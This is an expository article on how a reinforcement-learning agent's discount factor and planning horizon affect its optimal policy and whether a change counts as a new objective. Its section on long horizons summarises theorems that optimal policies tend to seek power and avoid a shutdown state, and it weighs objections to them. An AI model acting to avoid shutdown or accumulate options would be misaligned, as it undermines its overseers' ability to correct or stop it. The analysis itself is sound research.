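# When a changed discount factor or planning horizon changes an agent's objective

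## Rewards, discount factors and planning horizons

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Economists use discount factors to model saving and spending. Computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Two agents can get the same rewards for the same events and still act differently because one gives distant rewards more weight. A single agent can also act differently after its designer changes γ. It is not obvious whether that change gives the agent a new objective or only changes how it pursues the old one.

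### Agents, policies and returns

The standard model of reinforcement learning has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the per-step reward. A warehouse robot might receive 1 whenever it delivers a parcel and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a policy as a mapping from each possible history of actions, rewards and observations to the next action, so a policy also covers situations that the agent may never meet.

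A policy produces a stream of rewards, and comparing two policies takes a single number for each stream. That number is the return. If rₜ stands for the reward t steps from now, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and a reward ten steps away for about 0.35. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in the environment.

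In a task that ends after a known number of steps, the rewards can be added up without discounting. In a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have an infinite total, so we can't compare them by their totals. At γ = 0.9, their returns are 10 and 20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this as one mathematical advantage of discounting, since the return is always finite when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The other advantage is computational. The standard method for working out how good each situation is starts with guesses and updates them repeatedly. With γ below 1, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses are sure to converge. Neither advantage depends on a preference for early rewards over late ones. Researchers can also avoid discounting in endless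 tasks by maximising the long-run average reward per step.

### Where discounting comes from

The discounting formula is older than reinforcement learning. Nineteenth-century economists such as John Rae attributed people's impatience to several motives, including the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. In 1937, Paul Samuelson replaced these motives with a single parameter, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. His discounted-utility model adds up a person's utility (roughly, well-being) in each period, weighting utility k periods away by (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ, where ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor is then γ = 1/(1+ρ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent per step. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure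 utility and needed discounting only as a step in the procedure. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, but economists quickly adopted the model. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, then found that people who are free to reconsider a plan later generally won't stick to it unless their discount rate is constant. Reinforcement learning adopted discounting along with the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions for which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites Richard Bellman's work of 1957. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, were among those who applied this model to tasks with delayed consequences. In a later handbook chapter, *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto described the discounted return as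 the kind that researchers most commonly study.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets a rough planning horizon, the distance over which rewards still matter to the agent, although no reward's weight ever reaches zero. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with an imperfect model of the environment, also uses. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. This sum is 10 at γ = 0.9, so an endless stream of discounted rewards carries as much total weight as ten undiscounted ones, and it rises to 100 at γ = 0.99.

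The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ, is the delay at which a reward's weight has fallen to one half. It is 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a more general measure, defining an agent's horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. With exponential discounting, where weights shrink by the same factor at every step, that number is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life again, and setting it to 0.01 gives the number of steps that hold 99% of the weight.

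| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), by ten. Two agents whose values of γ are close together and near 1 can therefore be very different.

An agent with a hard cut-off gives full weight to every reward fewer than H steps away and no weight to anything later. Lattimore and Hutter point out that programs for two-player games often work this way, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. They call this a constant horizon, which moves forward with the agent, and distinguish it from a fixed lifetime, where the agent ignores all rewards after a particular date.

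An agent with γ = 0.9 and an agent with H = 10 have the same total weight to distribute, but they can still rank the same rewards differently. For the agent with H = 10, a reward of 1 counts the same now as nine steps from now, while the discounting agent always ranks the earlier of two equal rewards higher. The discounting agent also gives some weight to rewards that the other agent ignores. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.0052, so a reward of 200 at that distance still beats a reward of 1 now. The agent with H = 10 gives no weight to a reward 50 steps away, however large it is. The discounting agent's effective horizon of 10 therefore summarizes its weights, and rewards beyond it still count.

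### One choice at two discount factors

Suppose an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after five steps, and every other reward is zero. The early option has a return of γ and the late option a return of 2γ⁵. Dividing both by γ shows that the late option has the higher return when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above 0.841.

At γ = 0.8 the early reward is worth 0.80 and the late one 0.66, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0.9 the values are 0.90 and 1.18, so the agent waits for the 2. The agent prefers a reward of 2 to an earlier reward of 1 exactly when the extra wait is shorter than the half-life. The extra wait here is four steps, and the half-life is 3.1 steps at γ = 0.8 and 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9. With a hard cut-off instead of discounting, the agent would take the 1 at H = 5, however large the later reward, and the 2 at H = 6.

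No γ below 1 is high enough to make the agent always wait for the larger reward. At γ = 0.99, for example, it waits 60 extra steps but not 70. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states more generally that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

The switch occurs at a different γ in other environments. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent takes the left branch when γ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above 0.5. Changing γ can also affect more elaborate planners, but how much depends on the task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two agents that must gather observations about a hidden state. One plans for reward alone, and the other also values the information it expects to gain. In two tasks that require several observations, the agents behaved identically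 at γ = 0.9 because the horizon was too short for them to benefit from later observations. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. In a third task, where one type of observation is available, both agents succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every γ tested.

### Whether the objective has changed

In the choice between 1 and 2, the agent behaves differently at γ = 0.8 than at γ = 0.9, although the rewards are the same. Has the objective changed?

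Per-step rewards alone do not determine how an agent chooses between rewards at different times. Ranking "1 after one step" against "2 after five steps" requires a rule that combines size with delay. Choosing 2 because it is larger also applies a rule, the undiscounted sum, which is the case γ = 1. This is a problem for the view that changing γ leaves the agent's objective unchanged. On that view, the per-step reward fixes what is worth having, and γ only governs how the agent trades one moment against another. Samuelson's model fits this view because, as Fievet explains, it starts with the utility function, and a new discount rate would change the present value of future utilities but not the function itself. Machine-learning practice often fits it too, since engineers commonly treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting they tune to make learning work.

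The opposite answer is that the objective has changed. An agent maximises the return, which ranks whole streams of rewards, and the new γ has reversed the ranking of two of them. Lattimore and Hutter note that multiplying all the weights by one positive constant leaves the order of policies unchanged. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 does not scale the weights equally, since it multiplies the weight at one step by 1.125 and the weight at five steps by 1.80. Formal definitions also lend this answer some support. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) follows the common practice of listing the discount factor as part of the decision problem, next to the rewards.

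But this answer may count too many changes. Moving γ from 0.90 to 0.91 leaves the choice between 1 and 2 unchanged, but it reverses the choice when the larger reward comes seven steps after the smaller one, because the half-life rises from 6.6 steps to 7.3. If the agent never faces that second choice, it is unclear whether the reversal should matter. A new γ can also leave the agent's ranking of dated outcomes unchanged if the rewards are suitably adjusted. Fievet cites a 1982 result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that many different pairs of a discount rate and a utility function can represent the same preferences over such outcomes.

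A third answer is that it depends on what the discount factor stands for. Frederick and colleagues separate time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, which is a preference for having utility sooner for its own sake. Moghimi and colleagues note that γ in reinforcement learning can encode a time preference, model an unknown stopping time, or reduce the errors and variance that distant rewards bring into learning. Knowing the value of γ is not enough to tell which of these purposes it serves.

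Whether raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the agent's objective depends on what γ represents. If it represents impatience, the agent now accepts a trade that it used to refuse, and it seems natural to call that a new objective. But γ may instead be the probability that the agent survives each step, a justification for exponential discounting that Lattimore and Hutter mention. In that case, 0.66 is the undiscounted reward the agent can expect from waiting, which is 2 times the 33 percent chance of surviving five steps. Someone who learns that the survival rate is really 90 percent has corrected a belief about the world, and the agent can still maximise expected total reward. The discount factor may also be a planning device. *POMRL* separates the discount factor used to evaluate a plan from a lower one that the agent uses when planning with limited data. An engineer who raises the lower factor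 because more data have come in does not change how plans are evaluated.

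## How the best policy changes as the discount factor rises

In the choice between a reward of 1 after one step and 2 after five steps, the best action switches once, at γ = 0.841. Other environments can have many switches, but the number is finite if the environment has finitely many states (the situations the agent can be in) and actions. The best policy then stays the same over intervals of γ and changes only at the points between them.

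### Why the number of switches is finite

The value of a policy in a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Writing this out for every state gives a set of linear equations:

v = r + γPv

Here v lists the policy's value in each state, r lists the immediate rewards, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as one determinant divided by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so each value is a ratio of polynomials. For example, a policy that earns 1 now and every second step after that has the value 1/(1 − γ²).

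*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) completes the argument by counting ties between policies. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, and a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Two policies therefore either have equal values at every γ or tie at only finitely many. There is always a best policy that chooses its action from the current state alone, and a finite environment has finitely many policies of this kind. There are therefore finitely many pairs to compare, and so finitely many ties. No policy can overtake another between neighbouring ties, because values change smoothly with γ and the two policies would have to tie first.

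Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls a value of the discount factor γ an optimal policy shift if the set of best policies there differs from the set at slightly lower values. At a shift, the old and new best policies tie for best. The change can last for only a single value of γ. In one of Turner's examples, a shortcut is best at every γ, and another route ties with it only at γ = 0.5.

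### What happens close to γ = 1

There are finitely many ties, so one of them is the last before γ = 1, and above it the ranking of policies never changes. This gives David Blackwell's 1962 theorem that every finite environment has at least one policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible long-run average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step forever, and one also collects a bonus of 5 at the start. Their long-run average rewards are equal because the bonus's contribution to the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The policy with the bonus has the higher return at every γ, so the other policy cannot be Blackwell-optimal.

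How close to 1 is close enough? Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which the best policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. They distinguish it from the point after which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays best, which can be lower. In their example an agent chooses once among three actions:

- a₁ pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so its value is always 1.
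- a₂ pays 0, then 6, then −8, for a value of 6γ − 8γ².
- a₃ pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, for a value of (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Action a₂ is worth more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. From 1/2 upward, a₁ is always a best action, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal one. But a₃ ties with a₁ at γ = 3/4, where both are worth 1, so a program that solves the problem at that γ could return a₃. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the effective horizon by twenty but leaves the best action unchanged, so the agent's behaviour in this environment alone would not reveal a change in its objective.

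An engineer who knew the threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ just above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough when all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. They derive it by limiting how close a polynomial's root can be to 1 without equaling 1. The formula is extremely conservative. For an environment with two states, no chance events and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a γ of about 1 − 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, or an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible, since theirs relies on a theorem about polynomials in general.

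The threshold also depends on the environment. In the choice between a reward of 1 and a later reward of 2, a longer extra wait raises it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a finite collection of tasks, each of limited length, still has a highest threshold below 1. For any γ above it, the best policies for each task stay the same and also maximise the undiscounted total. With infinitely many tasks, the thresholds can get arbitrarily close to 1, as they do in the choice between 1 and 2 when the extra wait has no limit.

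*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the idea to two-player games. Fixing one player's policy leaves the other player with an ordinary Markov decision process. If γ is above the thresholds of all the decision processes formed this way, any pair of policies that is optimal at γ is Blackwell-optimal for the game.

### More patience can restore an earlier choice

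It is tempting to think of a rising γ as moving an agent steadily from quick rewards towards slow ones. That is right for the choice between 1 and 2, but it fails with only three time steps. Let option A pay 0.4, 0 and 1, and let option B pay 0, 1.3 and 0. Their returns are 0.4 + γ² and 1.3γ, which are equal when

γ² − 1.3γ + 0.4 = (γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8) = 0

Option A is best when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and option B is best in between.

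| γ | Return of A (0.4, 0, 1) | Return of B (0, 1.3, 0) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | A |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.17 | A |

Very impatient and very patient agents both take A, the former for the immediate 0.4 and the latter because A's total of 1.4 is larger than 1.3. At γ = 0.65, the agent gives enough weight to the next step to give up the 0.4, but it discounts the final reward by more than half.

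Subtracting B's rewards from A's gives 0.4, −1.3 and 1, the coefficients of a polynomial in the discount factor. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. These coefficients change sign twice, so the preference between A and B can switch at most twice as the discount factor rises. In the choice between 1 and 2, the difference changes sign only once, so the preference can switch at most once, and only in one direction.

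Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no general limit on how many times the best action can change as the discount factor rises. For any even number of chosen points between 0 and 1, there is an environment with two actions in which the best action switches at exactly those points. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states whose rewards make its return a polynomial in the discount factor that equals 1 at each chosen point. For switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards along the chain are about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The action that ends the task is then best below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 0.8.

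Most of these switches make little difference to the return. For discount factors between 0.2 and 0.8, the two returns in this example differ by at most half a percent, so a learning program with slightly inaccurate estimates would probably miss the pattern. The theorem still shows that patience can't be inferred from behaviour in general, because two agents with the same rewards and the same best policy can have very different discount factors, while an agent with a discount factor between theirs acts differently.

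### Which environments allow a shift

Some environments have no shifts whatever the rewards are. Turner gives an exact test for deterministic environments, where each action has a single certain result and rewards depend only on the state. Call the states that an agent can reach in one step the children of its current state. Some reward function makes the best action at the start change with γ if and only if the start has two children, A and B, and B has a child C that is not a child of A, with at least one of these conditions also true:

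- C is not a child of the start.
- The agent can neither stay in A nor move from A to B in one step.

The test is whether the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Suppose the agent can go to A, which leads to a dead end, or to B, which leads to C and then to the same dead end. The reward is 1 in A, 3 in C and 0 everywhere else. Going to A returns γ and going through B returns 3γ², so the best action changes from A to B as γ rises past 1/3.

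If both conditions fail, going through B is never best. Suppose the start leads directly to C, and the agent can stay in A indefinitely. An impatient agent picks A over B because A has the higher immediate reward. For B to become best at some higher γ, its value V(B) must be at least the value of staying in A forever, so A's reward is at most (1 − γ)V(B). B's reward is smaller still. Since V(B) equals B's reward plus γV(C), V(C) must be greater than V(B), and the agent does better by going straight to C. The same inequality holds if the agent can move from A to B instead of staying in A.

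In the extreme case, every state leads directly to every state, including itself. No state C can pass the test, and at every γ the best policy is to move to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Turner thinks the vast majority of deterministic environments allow shifts, because the test is easy to pass.

An environment that allows a shift need not have one under the rewards it actually contains. Turner lists several kinds of reward function that never produce shifts:

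- Every state has the same reward, so all policies are equally good.
- The environment is deterministic and only one state has a reward of 1, with 0 elsewhere. The best policy takes the shortest path to that state at every γ.
- The environment is deterministic, some states in which the agent can stay put share one reward, and all other states share another. If the first reward is higher, the agent should reach one of those states as fast as possible and remain there.
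- The environment is deterministic, all states that the agent can return to share one reward, and all others share another.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant does not create a shift in any of these cases, but reversing the sign of every reward can.

γ matters little in many navigation tasks because only one state is rewarded. A robot that gets a reward only at its charging station, for example, should take the shortest path there whatever γ is. This may not hold when actions have random outcomes. In Turner's counterexample, an action reaches the only rewarded state with probability 1/2 and otherwise misses it. The best policy changes at γ = 1/2, where an even chance of a reward one step away is worth as much as a certain reward two steps away.

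Turner also limits how many shifts an environment can have. If |S| is the number of states, the value of each policy is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most |S|, and the difference between two policies has a numerator of degree at most 2|S|. One of its roots is at γ = 0, where both policies collect only the reward of the state they start in. That leaves at most 2|S| − 1 ties for γ between 0 and 1. The earlier paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a slightly looser limit of 2|S| + 1, which it took from a 1968 article by Steven Lippman. The paper then adds up all the pairs of policies that could tie:

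number of shifts ≤ (2|S| + 1) × Σₛ nₛ(nₛ − 1)/2

Here nₛ is the number of different patterns of future visits that policies can produce from state s. The example with A, B, C and a dead end has five states, counting the start, and only the start offers a choice. The formula allows up to 11 shifts with the paper's constant and up to 9 with the thesis's, but this environment has at most one.

### A walking speed that does not depend on γ

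A designer can also choose rewards so that the best policy does not depend on γ. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated pedestrians to walk at the speed that uses the least energy. In their model, a person walking at speed v uses eₛ + e_w v² of energy per second per kilogram of body weight, with typical values of 2.23 for eₛ and 1.26 for e_w. Walking too fast wastes energy on movement, and walking too slowly wastes energy because the person uses the fixed amount eₛ every second for longer. The speed that uses the least energy over a fixed distance is √(eₛ/e_w), or about 1.33 metres per second.

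The obvious reward for a pedestrian is the negative of the energy used. But walking slowly makes the trip longer, and discounting shrinks the penalty for the energy used in the extra time at the end. The best speed then falls between 0 and 1.33, depending on γ and the distance. At a typical γ of about 0.99, not moving at all can be best.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues add a guiding term that rewards progress towards the goal. They show that the best speed is independent of γ when the term pays 2√(eₛe_w) per metre, about 3.35 here. This is exactly the least energy that a metre of walking can cost. For someone walking straight to the goal, the reward per second becomes

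−eₛ − e_w v² + 2√(eₛe_w) v = −(√eₛ − √e_w v)²

The energy term is zero at the most energy-efficient speed and negative at every other speed, so no set of positive weights on the time steps can make a slower or faster walk better. The result therefore also covers hyperbolic discounting. The guiding term adds the same undiscounted total to every trip that reaches the goal, so it doesn't change how those trips rank by energy.

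The proof covers one pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, while the evidence for crowds comes from training runs. In one scenario, 40 agents started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. Kwiatkowski and colleagues first taught agents to seek the goal, then switched them to a reward based on energy alone. At γ = 0.99 the agents ended up standing still, while at γ = 1 they kept their earlier performance. When other agents trained on the energy reward from the start, those with the guiding term scored 67 on a measure of energy use that also penalised unfinished trips, and those without it scored about 460. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute part of that gap to a separate learning problem, in which agents that have not yet found the goal can reduce their losses by slowing down.

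### Long horizons and keeping options open

When rewards are drawn at random, a longer horizon can make the action that leaves more options open more likely to be best. Suppose an agent can go left to a state where it must stay forever, or right to a hub from which it can choose one of three such states. Draw the reward of each state independently from the same continuous distribution. When γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters, so left and right are each best with probability about 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the hub's reward stops mattering, and the agent should head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Three of those four are on the right, so the probability that going right is best approaches 3/4.

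Turner and colleagues generalise this to rewards that are not random. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They count one set of long-run outcomes as larger than another if it contains a copy of the other after swapping some pairs of states. Their theorem also requires that the remaining outcomes that matter share no states with either set. For agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case γ = 1, at least as many reassignments favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also has an extra outcome that matters, the reverse does not hold.

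This applies to shutdown if the environment represents it as a single state the agent can never leave. When the agent could instead end up in several other permanent states, most reassignments favour avoiding shutdown. The paper's example is Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open.

This tendency does not always require a long horizon. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every γ, provided that one action's possible futures contain a step-by-step copy of the other's. In the example above, the left branch would need an intermediate state before its final state, to match the hub on the right. Going right would then be favoured at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit γ = 1, the timing no longer has to match, so the result covers many more environments.

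The paper also measures the options themselves. It defines the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best return an agent can get from there. The definition leaves out the state's own immediate reward and rescales the result so that it does not grow with the horizon:

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best return − immediate reward)

If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that lets the agent choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3. Power does not always rise with γ. If the agent can either stay in a state or visit a neighbouring one from which it must return immediately, the first state's power falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the neighbouring state.

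Power varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that best policies tend to seek power at these values, so it proves less about them than its title might suggest. By Blackwell's theorem, each reward function has a threshold below 1 above which every best policy also maximises average reward, and for any finite list of reward functions, the highest threshold works for all of them. But that threshold may be extremely close to 1, and discounting can still break ties between policies with the same average reward.

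An action that leads to more power also isn't always a good choice. In one small environment in the paper, with random rewards and γ = 1, such an action is best with probability only 1/3, because seeking power there is a detour. An agent may also be unable to use the options it has. Turner and colleagues describe a state with three possible outcomes, two of which each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. A learner that hasn't found those actions has more real choice in a state with two easily reached outcomes. The theorems assume that the agent follows a best policy and can observe the whole state, which is rarely true of trained systems.

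The most important objection is that the theorems define "most" by counting every reassignment of rewards equally, which tells us little about the rewards engineers will actually choose. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. That reply depends on how designers choose rewards, which the theorems do not address.

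## Which tests of a changed objective a new discount factor passes or fails

Whether a new discount factor changes an agent's objective depends on what must stay the same for the objective to count as unchanged. There are four natural candidates, and each gives a test. Suppose for now that only the discount factor γ changes, not the per-step rewards.

| Test | What has to stay the same | Result when only γ changes |
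|---|---|---|
| Reward test | The reward function, which is the rule that assigns per-step rewards | Always passes |
| One-environment test | The set of best policies in one particular environment | Passes or fails, depending on the environment and the two values of γ |
| Every-environment test | The set of best policies in every possible environment | Always fails |
| Ranking test | The ranking of all reward sequences | Always fails |

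A change in γ automatically passes the reward test, because the test compares only the rewards. But comparing rewards is a poor way to compare objectives even when γ is fixed. Doubling every reward changes the reward function but leaves the preferences the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that if all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of policies.

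Whether a new discount factor passes the one-environment test depends on the old and new values and on the environment. In the choice between a reward of 1 after one step and 2 after five steps, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 fails because it changes the optimal choice, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 passes. In some environments, every change to γ passes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes one where the next state is random whatever the agent does. If rewards there depend only on the state, all policies are equally good at any γ.

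Gleave and colleagues also give an example of why agreement in one environment is weak evidence of a shared objective. A user ranks three states, and an agent has learned the right favourite but ranks the other two in the wrong order. As long as the agent can reach the favourite, it does what the user wants. If the favourite becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the state the user likes least.

### Why the two strictest tests always fail

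Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 0.95 after one step and a reward of 1 after two steps. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 0.855 and 0.81, so the agent takes the sooner reward. At γ = 0.99 they are about 0.94 and 0.98, so it waits. The change in γ fails the every-environment test because the best policy in this environment changes. It also fails the ranking test because the agent's ranking of the two reward sequences reverses.

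The example works because 0.95 lies between 0.9 and 0.99. For any two discount factors, we can pick a number r between them and offer a choice between a reward of r at one step and a reward of 1 at the next. The agent with the lower γ takes r, and the agent with the higher γ waits. Even a change from 0.90 to 0.91 fails the test when r = 0.905.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general version for arbitrary lists of weights. Two lists give the same best policies in every environment if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other. Their theorem concerns the weights that one agent uses at different moments, but it also applies to two agents. They prove that the weights must be proportional by using a similar choice between a reward of r at one time and a reward of 1 at another. An agent is indifferent when r equals the ratio of the two weights. If two agents always choose alike, they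 must be indifferent at the same r, so all their ratios match. The weights for γ and γ' are not proportional, because their ratio at time t, (γ'/γ)ᵗ, changes with t.

The two strict tests detect a change but don't measure its size. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of r and a reward of 1 ten steps later. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 reverses this choice only if r is between about 0.35 and 0.39, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 reverses the choice for any r between about 0.35 and 0.90.

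The comparison also assumes that a time step stays the same length. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that discount factors depend on how finely we divide time, for the same reason that annual interest rates are higher than monthly ones. If an engineer halves the length of each step and raises γ from 0.9 to √0.9, or about 0.949, a reward due at a given clock time keeps its weight, so the time preference stays the same.

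### Rewards that hide a new discount factor

Changing the rewards as well can cancel the effect of a new discount factor γ'. One way is to multiply the reward at step t by (γ/γ')ᵗ. In the choice between 0.95 and 1, this turns the rewards into about 0.864 and 0.826. At γ' = 0.99 their returns are then 0.855 and 0.81, the same as at γ = 0.9. The method preserves the return of every policy, but it makes rewards depend on the time step, so a state that the agent can reach at different steps needs a different reward at each one.

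Proposition E.30, from the appendix of the power-seeking paper by Turner and colleagues, avoids dated rewards. It applies when each reward depends only on the agent's current state. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s with rewards R and discount factor γ. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which applies the earlier equation for a policy's value to the best policy:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ E[V*(s')]

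Here s' is the next state, E is the average over chance events, and maxₐ picks the best action. We want new rewards R' that make the same V* satisfy the equation at γ':

V*(s) = R'(s) + γ' maxₐ E[V*(s')]

Solving for R' gives

R'(s) = V*(s) − γ' maxₐ E[V*(s')]

The Bellman equation has only one solution when γ' is below 1, so V* is also the highest expected return for R' at γ'. The best actions are still those that maximise E[V*(s')], so an agent with R' and γ' has the same best policies and best returns as an agent with R and γ. Both discount factors must be above 0, because at γ = 0 the future has no weight and all actions tie.

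Combining the two equations for V* gives another way to write the new rewards:

R'(s) = R(s) − (γ' − γ) maxₐ E[V*(s')]

When γ rises, the agent gives more weight to the future. The new rewards subtract that extra weight, as measured along the best path.

For example, take the earlier environment in which the agent goes to A when γ is below 1/3 and through B to C when it is above. Let B also lead to a new state E, which has a reward of 2 and leads to the dead end, and let the start lead straight to the dead end as well. The best choice at the start still switches at 1/3. Turner and colleagues' formula gives rewards that make an agent with γ' = 0.9 choose A, as it would with the original rewards at γ = 0.2:

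| State | Reward R | V* at γ = 0.2 | New reward R' for γ' = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | −2.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the new rewards and γ' = 0.9, B is worth −2.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.6, the same as originally. Someone who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell that γ had changed.

But the new rewards do not preserve the ranking of worse policies, such as going through B to E and going straight to the dead end. With the original rewards and γ = 0.2, B followed by E is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on arrival in B, and the dead end is worth 0. With the new rewards and γ' = 0.9, B followed by E is worth −2.1 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.3, so the dead end is better. The penalty in B offsets the extra weight on C's reward of 3, so it is too large for an agent that goes to E, where the reward is only 2.

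This matters if the environment changes. If A and C become unreachable, the agent with the original rewards and γ = 0.2 goes through B to E, while the agent with the new rewards and γ' = 0.9 goes straight to the dead end. The formula uses V* and the probabilities of moving between states, so the designer has to recompute R' whenever the environment changes. The new rewards pass the one-environment test but don't restore the agent's old objective in general.

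Turner and colleagues use the proposition to show that the choice of γ does not limit which behaviour can be uniquely best. If a pattern of visits to states is uniquely best for some reward function at one γ strictly between 0 and 1, then for every other γ in that range, some reward function also makes it uniquely best.

### Shaping terms are tied to one discount factor

Designers often add rewards to guide a learning program, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. A badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s':

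γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The terms cancel when an agent with the same γ adds up its discounted rewards. Entering a state adds its potential with weight γᵗ⁺¹, and the next step subtracts the same potential with the same weight. In an endless task with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can affect that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

At a different discount factor γ', the cancellation is incomplete. We can split the term into a part that has the right form for γ' and a remainder:

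γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The part in brackets cancels as before. Over the whole sequence, the agent's return therefore changes by

−Φ(s₀) + Σ γ'ᵗ(γ − γ')Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The sum depends on which states the agent visits. If γ' is higher than γ, the agent in effect loses (γ' − γ)Φ on every step that ends in a state with potential Φ, so a bonus meant to attract it to promising states now penalises it for being in them.

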